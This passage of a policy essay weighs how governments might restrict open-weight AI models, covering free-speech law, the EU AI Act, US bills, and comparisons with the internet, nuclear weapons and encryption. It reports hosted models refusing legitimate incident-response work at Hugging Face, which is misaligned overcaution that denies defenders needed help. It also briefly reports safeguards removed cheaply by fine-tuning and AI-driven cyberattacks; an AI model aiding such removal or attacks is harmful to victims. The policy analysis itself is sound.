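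The House report also describes a case that supports Amodei's point about who would obey a ban. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule against American businesses using DeepSeek would not have affected the attacker.

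Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls an outright American ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true of private copies, but Washington could discourage most business use without a ban. Axios' sources expected purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on companies to be enough. These measures could prevent dependence on Chinese suppliers, because the companies officials worry about generally follow the law and dislike bad publicity, but they would do very little to stop cyberattacks.

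Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any model into the American market if it passes tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. This is fairer than judging a model by its country of origin, and it would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards. But the proposal relies on the same companies for enforcement. A model that failed would disappear from American cloud services but remain available from a hub abroad.

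### Are weights speech?

Since existing copies are so hard to restrict, a government has its best chance to restrict open weights before they are published. In the United States, that is also when the constitutional objection is strongest, because courts applying the First Amendment's protection of free speech are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring permission before someone publishes.

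The closest precedent comes from the early web. In the 1990s, American law treated encryption software as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he needed an export licence to publish a program he had written. In 1999, an appeals court panel ruled two to one that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court reached a new decision.

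Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ from source code because people read source code, whereas weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, treating language models as "pure speech" because they are built from human expression and model how it works. A law restricting them would then have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and to restrict no more than necessary. The article still accepts that lawmakers can regulate AI systems. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between. It points out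 that a chatbot can express an opinion that neither the user nor anyone at the company holds, so it is odd to treat the output as one person speaking to another. But it doesn't claim that weights and outputs have no constitutional protection.

The case for protection seems strongest when researchers publish weights so that others can check a result, as Muennighoff's team did. Those weights are part of a scientific argument, even though nobody can read them the way they read code. A company that publishes a model to sell cloud services has a weaker claim to protection, but a licensing law would probably apply to both.

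Restrictions on foreign weights also raise the question of Americans' right to receive publications from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. In January 2025, however, it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, largely because of the data the app collected on its users. That reasoning fits a chatbot hosted in China better than a downloaded model, which can run without sending any data back.

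Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film in another 1965 case. It said that a censor must decide quickly, must prove that a film is unprotected, and needs a prompt court ruling to keep it off the screen. A weights regulator could work under similar rules, but it would need tests that give clear answers within weeks, and it would have to show a judge that a model was dangerous before anyone had misused it.

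### China, the European Union and Congress

China's government faces no comparable obstacle. Webster writes that it could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. So far it has chosen not to. It insists on both openness and control, as Xi Jinping did in his July speech, and its rules on generative AI commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally. Xi's phrase "open source and openness" appeared in a national AI plan in 2017, before modern language models existed, so it isn't a new promise about weights.

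Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the releases. A dissident with a private model would still have to reach other people through Chinese platforms, which verify identities and monitor what users post. The best models also need expensive hardware, and developers train the models to observe some political limits. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to end the releases. He wrote this two months before the ministries drafted their limits on exporting tools for finding software flaws.

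The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law in force. It has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, calls the Act a notable exception among AI laws, many of which don't yet distinguish open from closed models. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the required technical documentation, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A licence that limits use by large companies, as Llama's does, would not qualify for the exemption.

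The exemption ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can also designate less expensive models. Engineers usually estimate a model's training computation by allowing six calculations for each active weight and each token of training text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

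6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold, so a capable model that 16 companies were selling in 2025 would not automatically have faced the stricter rules.

Developers of models above the threshold have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. But a developer that has published weights may never hear about an incident, and can remove only the copy on its own download page. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with open models. Özcan and colleagues compared the EU, the US, China and the UK and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly.

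Congress has passed nothing comparable. On 4 December, the AI policy publication Transformer described three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

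Requiring approval before release would matter most for open weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Liability would also affect developers that publish weights more than others if courts held them responsible for copies that other people had altered. Either rule would be much easier to enforce against Amazon than against Moonshot, which can publish from Beijing. Amodei acknowledges this problem with his own proposal for mandatory testing, which he says would need to be global and have China's agreement. He thinks China might accept limited cooperation to prevent biological weapons, since it would be as exposed to them as anyone else.

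## Is a model the same kind of thing as a network?

The companies that signed the industry letter in July 2026 compared open weights with the open-source software that supports most of the internet. An obvious objection is that a network carries what people make, while a model supplies an ability of its own. The internet can deliver a program that breaks into a bank, but somebody has to write the program first, and a model can do that.

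Vint Cerf and Lawrence Lessig have both long defended the open internet, but they draw very different lessons from it for AI.

### Cerf's advice and Lessig's warning

Cerf and Mallik Tatipamula, an executive at the telecoms company Ericsson, set out seven lessons in *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* (Communications of the ACM, 2025). Drawing on the end-to-end argument for one of them, they say the web and streaming flourished because the network delivered packets without controlling applications. They want AI builders to keep shared infrastructure, such as the systems that host models, equally simple, and to put the intelligence in many separate agents at the edge instead of in "one foundational model". They also object that a few big companies control AI, and call for a neutral standards body, an "IETF for AI".

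It is hard to tell whether a model is more like the edge of a network or its infrastructure. Routers could stay simple because they only had to pass packets along. A model is valuable for what it has learned, so making it that simple would leave nothing worth sharing. If we count a model as part of the edge, like a program on a user's own computer, Cerf's principle supports letting people download it. If we count it as infrastructure, the principle gives little guidance, because the infrastructure is now the intelligent part. Tatipamula and Cerf put models in a layer beneath agents and applications, which suggests they see models as infrastructure. They don't discuss published weights or deliberate misuse.

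Bucknall and colleagues found a closer counterpart to the internet in the protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other, such as the Model Context Protocol. Like TCP/IP, these protocols let systems built by different people work together. The Model Context Protocol gives agents access to tools through small programs called servers. About 15 months after its launch, a researcher counted more than 70,000 potential servers. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected machines.

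Cerf's advice suits these protocols well. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI, Google and other companies. That is a step towards a neutral body, although Bucknall and colleagues still worry that too few people and companies make the decisions. But an open protocol also works with closed models, so a company could follow nearly all of Cerf's advice without publishing any weights.

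Lessig, a Harvard law professor, founded Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing creative work. He was also among the scholars who used the end-to-end argument against internet service providers favouring some traffic over the rest. In a July 2024 essay for The Economist, he argued that people must balance what they can learn from model weights against the enormous risk of misusing highly capable models. "At some point, that risk is clearly too great," he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*.

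Pedro's blog post *Should AI models be freely available by Lawrence Lessig* (2024) summarises Lessig's essay as a proposal to share a model's source code, its training data and the code that runs it without conditions, and to restrict only the weights. Most developers of open-weight models do almost the reverse, publishing the weights and keeping the training data private. Lessig's proposal would let students and researchers learn how a powerful model works, but only people who could afford to train one would have a copy.

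In Transformer's interview *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, Lessig compared publishing a model to giving away a bomb that you may be unable to defuse. He thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and he accepted that people in the developing world would depend on open projects for access to AI. He said he would be reassured by switches in chips that could stop a dangerous model, safeguards that users can't remove, and better ways to control AI systems. Since then, researchers have made safeguards harder to remove by filtering training data, but a determined user can still defeat them.

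### The nuclear comparison

Lessig pointed out that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. He was answering the familiar argument that openness made software safer and will do the same for AI. His comparison shows that openness can be right for Linux and wrong for something else, so defenders of open weights need evidence about models, but it doesn't show that a model is like a bomb.

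Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph*, a newsletter essay in favour of American leadership in open-source AI, points out that the United States would never sell an adversary a nuclear bomb, but might well sell, or even give away, software tools that the adversary then uses to help build such weapons. A general model is hard to place between these two cases because, unlike a bomb, it has more than one use, and the same file can help with office work and weapons research.

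A capable model can also help with defence in a way that a bomb can't. A software maker can use one to find and repair a flaw, which then can't be used against anyone who installs the repair. A country that acquires a bomb can threaten to retaliate, but it can't make anyone else's bomb stop working. This difference supports the case for defenders in the July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, but only for hacking. Knowing how someone might modify a virus doesn't by itself protect anyone from it, so Lessig's comparison fits biological weapons better than it fits hacking.

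Nuclear weapons are easier to control than model weights in one respect, because making one takes rare material and large plants that inspectors can visit, whereas anyone can copy weights onto a disk. Gomes calls the role of his proposed AI agency "analogous, though not identical" to that of the nuclear inspectors. Even unpublished weights may be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of such a theft.

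Lessig's position also needs a way to tell when a model has become too dangerous. Dries Buytaert, who founded Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, supports open weights but accepts that some models should stay private. In *Responsibility follows control*, he proposes two conditions for blocking a release. Publishing the model must make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools do, and blocking it must reduce the danger rather than just send people to another country or website. In July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had made catastrophic harm much easier, though he expected that one eventually would.

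Lessig and Buytaert would both publish ordinary models and hold back catastrophic ones, so they disagree less than the talk of bombs suggests. They probably differ on what to do when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. Buytaert wants clear evidence before a government blocks anything, while Lessig thinks our poor understanding of how people could misuse AI is itself a reason for caution.

### Where protection against misuse belongs

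The end-to-end argument came from network design, but it applies more widely. Blumenthal and Clark describe it as a principle for general-purpose systems on which people build applications, and give an operating system as another example. A model is also such a system. Saltzer and colleagues asked which part of a system has the knowledge needed to carry out a function completely. For preventing misuse, that knowledge includes what the user is trying to do.

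Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model often lacks the context to determine whether its output will be used for harm. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as many legitimate office emails do every day. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model that had to avoid all phishing would have to stop writing emails. They see the same problem with disinformation, citing research that found true but misleading posts on social media did 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. Propagandists could ask a perfectly truthful model to summarise news stories, then add the misleading context themselves.

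A model's refusals therefore catch some problems but not all, like the checks inside the network in the file-transfer example. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where people use the output. An email scanner or a list of dangerous web addresses can stop a phishing email whether a person, a hosted model or an open one wrote it.

A model that can't determine a user's purpose may also refuse people it should help, as happened to Hugging Face after July's break-in. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the company's staff had more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions to analyse, but the hosted models refused requests containing real attack commands, which any accurate record of an attack has to include. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models, but advised organisations to have their own vetted model as a backup.

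Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. The two originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it because a model can't detect whether the subject consented. Many developers block all nudity anyway, since refusing every nude image restricts users much less than refusing every email.

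That correction suggests judging a safeguard by how much it blocks that honest people need, rather than by whether the model has information about the user's purpose. Even a crude safeguard can be worthwhile if it blocks little of this. Removing detailed material on biological weapons from a general chatbot's training data may pass this test, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lost little other ability. Refusing all help with computer code would fail it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket statements don't help. The end-to-end argument allows partial checks of this kind.

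Part of the 2024 essay is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, and they discussed an AI that could automate a whole attack only as a possibility that testers should watch for. Kimi K3 has since completed a whole attack in a simulation. A model that breaks into a network by itself has far more context than one that writes a single email. That context may even identify the network's owner, but it still may not show whether the owner has hired the person giving the instructions.

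They also acknowledged an advantage of hosted models. A single request is hard to judge, but an operator can look back over hundreds of requests from the same account and compare them with a past attack.

The original argument also assumed that both ends wanted the function performed. Clark and Blumenthal revisit this assumption in *The end-to-end argument and application design*, using the example of a woman in St. Louis who is moving a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. She asks both computers for a checksum and compares the results. This catches accidental damage, but a computer programmed to damage the file can report the checksum of the undamaged version. A safeguard inside a malicious user's copy of a model is no more reliable, because that user controls the machine it runs on.

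They therefore propose a "trust-to-trust argument", in which a function belongs wherever the people who depend on it can trust someone to perform it properly. For instance, email users often rely on their provider's spam filter, which can catch more than a filter at home because it compares messages sent to many people. The people who depend on protection from AI misuse are its possible victims. They might trust a filter in their browser or a fraud check at their bank, but they have no reason to trust the attacker's computer.

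This is a good reason to strengthen defences around possible victims, but not to publish weights, because the same defences would work if everyone used hosted models. Some victims, such as the people Mali's intelligence service profiles, also have nothing to strengthen, because they never receive anything from the model that they could filter. The internet has a similar gap. Clark and Blumenthal note that two users who trust each other can encrypt their messages, but only measures inside the network can stop someone from flooding it with traffic. Network operators can take those measures, but a privately run model has no outside operator who could do the same.

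### Five differences between a network and a model

Whether the internet's history is a useful guide to open weights depends largely on five points.

| Question | The internet | A published model | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do users have to interoperate? | Yes, through shared protocols | No, a copy works by itself | Weakens it |
| Who pays to produce it? | At first, mainly the US Defense Department | Usually a company, while users pay to run it | Weakens it for training, strengthens it for running |
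| Can anyone change it after release? | Yes, but slowly | Only if each user agrees to switch | Weakens it |
| Where is the harmful ability? | In people and programs at the edge | Largely in the weights | Weakens it most |
| Does one user's copy affect others? | Yes, through the connection | Only through what the user does with it | Weakens it for faults, strengthens it for misuse |

Internet users need a shared protocol to communicate, so a popular one is hard to displace. In the 1980s, the European Community and large computer makers backed OSI, a rival to TCP/IP. By the early 1990s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, many of the committees designing OSI were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. People don't need to share an AI model in this way, so they can abandon a bad model more easily than a bad protocol, though it is also harder to impose a safer one on them.

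The internet's early protocols came from decades of publicly funded research and cost almost nothing to use, whereas companies pay for nearly all the leading open-weight models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face in May 2025, while two models from non-profit developers, Pythia and OLMo 2 7B, had about 900,000 and 29,000. The internet comparison can make the supply of open models look safer than it is, because TCP/IP never depended on a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars to replace it.

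The cost of running a model strengthens the comparison. Tan and colleagues call weights "inert" until someone supplies the computers, software and further training that make them useful. They imagine a library where every book is free but the collection is so large that ordinary readers have to hire a guide. The internet's protocols are also free, but nearly everyone pays a service provider for a connection, much as people who can't run a large model themselves pay an inference provider.

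Scott Alexander's case for waiting depends on what people can change after release. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he predicts that governments will do little about open weights until a serious attack, then panic and ban them. He thinks society can survive the wait. On the internet, a late response can still reach most of the system, because operators can filter traffic and software makers can patch machines, but a late ban on open weights would leave existing copies in use.

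Alexander partly answers this by arguing that people with a copy "can use it but not improve upon it" as a leading lab could. He expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, so an old copy would become less dangerous as defenders got better tools. But Z.ai's improvement of GLM-5.2 shows that a published model can still gain a lot of hacking ability, at least if a company with a lab's resources trains it further. Alexander also concedes that there may be no early warning in biology, because attacks are so rare that the first one to use AI might come after models had become far more capable.

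The most important difference is that a model can supply the skill to cause harm, whereas the internet mainly gives people who already have that skill access to targets. When Robert Morris disabled thousands of computers in 1988, the internet delivered his program, but he had the skill to write it. A novice who relies on a capable model for that skill loses it when he loses the model, while a skilled hacker cut off from the internet loses only his targets. The difference isn't absolute, because the internet also carries manuals and ready-made attack programs. But somebody had to write each of those, and a model can adapt an attack to a target that no manual covers.

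What a model can do also depends on the software around it. Buytaert points out that a model can write a database command, but the people who configure the software decide whether that command can run. He would regulate each of these decisions separately, much as governments do with cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. This approach suits accidents and careless businesses, but it is less useful against a criminal who runs a model privately, because the criminal also configures the software.

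Hosted models also have harmful abilities, sometimes behind weak safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using only ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The vulnerability is therefore not unique to open weights, although OpenAI can change or close its service.

On the internet, one person's poor security can harm others, because an attacker can use a badly protected computer to reach more machines. A faulty model in one hospital doesn't make another hospital's copy worse, so there is less need for everyone to adopt the same standard. Misuse of a model is more like the internet's problem, since the victims are usually outsiders who had no say in how the user set up the model. Attackers also reach many of those victims through the internet, with the model supplying the skill.

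### The personal computer as a comparison

Some of these differences disappear if we compare a model with the computers at the edge of the network. In *The Generative Internet*, Zittrain (2006) argued that defenders of the open internet had neglected the personal computer. He valued both the internet and the PC for being generative, meaning they could produce "unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". By his definition, a technology is more generative if it saves more effort, suits more tasks, and is easier to learn and to obtain. Paper is cheap and a child can learn to use it, whereas an aeroplane makes difficult journeys easy but is expensive, hard to fly and has few other uses.

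By this standard, open-weight models are highly generative. They can help with a wide range of tasks, and people can instruct them in ordinary language. The smaller ones are also easy to obtain, but the largest need hardware that few people own.

For private use of a model, the personal computer is a better comparison than the network, because it is a general tool that people can keep at home and use offline. The comparison also helps explain why secret training data hasn't prevented invention. Microsoft kept Windows' source code secret, but Zittrain considered Windows highly generative because outsiders could write programs for it and customers could install them without Microsoft's approval. Users of an open-weight model with undisclosed training data are in a similar position.

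Zittrain also expected pressure for control. A computer that can run anybody's program can also run a malicious one, and he feared that worried consumers would switch to locked-down devices, which he compared to gated communities. He was willing to compromise on the end-to-end argument to avoid that, and let internet service providers screen out viruses. By the same reasoning, people who want to keep running models privately might accept filters at inference providers if those filters reduced the pressure for a general ban.

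Zittrain also considered a computer with two modes, a green one for approved software and a red one for anything else. Hugging Face recommends much the same idea when it advises keeping safeguards on hosted models but having another model as a fallback. Zittrain saw difficulties with the two-mode computer, since somebody has to decide which software to approve, and employers might offer only computers that run in green mode.

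The comparison is weaker when it comes to harm. Someone has to write a harmful program before an ordinary computer can run it, while a capable model can do much of the writing. Zittrain also thought that the internet had not needed controls in its experimental days partly because the network "only carried bits". He contrasted it with an imaginary chemistry set that could do almost anything. Children could learn a great deal from the set, but one of them might endanger the whole neighbourhood.

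By 2006, Zittrain found the point about bits less convincing. He still thought society could leave computing more open than gene splicing, because misuse was less likely to cause physical harm and good uses were harder to identify in advance. A model that can help with both programming and biology doesn't fit neatly into either category. Zittrain's reasoning would support leaving its general abilities open while treating detailed help with dangerous viruses more like the chemistry set. Developers who filter training data are trying to do roughly that.

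### Published encryption as a comparison

Opponents of restrictions often compare open weights with encryption. The R Street Institute says open-weight models carry risks just as open-source cryptography does. *America Should Out-Open China*, from the cryptocurrency policy think tank Coin Center, calls Hugging Face's experience "the lesson of the first Crypto War all over again". In that dispute over encryption in the 1990s, the US government restricted exports and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities obtain the keys. Criminals could have used something else, while honest customers would have had less privacy.

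Encryption is a better guide than the network to what happens when a government tries to restrict something already published. Like model weights, encryption software is a file that works without its publisher's help, and nobody can take back the copies. Both have lawful and criminal uses, and a ban on either would mostly affect people who obey the law. The comparison also appeals to people who remember the dispute over encryption controls as a victory. According to Lawfare, Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption software remains foundational in Silicon Valley's imagination.

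Encryption is a poorer guide to the dangers of open-weight models. Its main harm to society is that it stops investigators from reading some of what they want to. Criminals also use it to lock victims' files and demand a ransom, but they first have to break into the victims' computers, which a capable model can help them do. People's communications generally become safer as more of them adopt strong encryption, but the effect of giving more people a model that finds software flaws depends on whether they repair those flaws or exploit them.

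Publication also helps encryption in a way that it doesn't help a model's safeguards. Experts try to break a published encryption method, and if they keep failing, people have more reason to trust it. The method can be public because its security depends on a key that each user keeps secret. An open-weight model's safeguards have no such key. Outsiders who study them may help the developer improve the next version, but they may also learn how to remove the safeguards from the current one.

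On the other hand, governments may find it easier to prevent the publication of models than of encryption. Bernstein wrote his program as a graduate student, and many other people could have written something similar. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, so a government would at least know whom to approach within its own borders.

Designs for 3D-printed guns are a closer precedent for a published file that gives people a dangerous ability. Lawfare mentions a case in which a federal appeals court upheld an order against distributing such files, with one judge dissenting. Like weights, the files are useless without a machine. But a gun design can only be used to make a gun, so banning one gives up far less than banning a general-purpose model.
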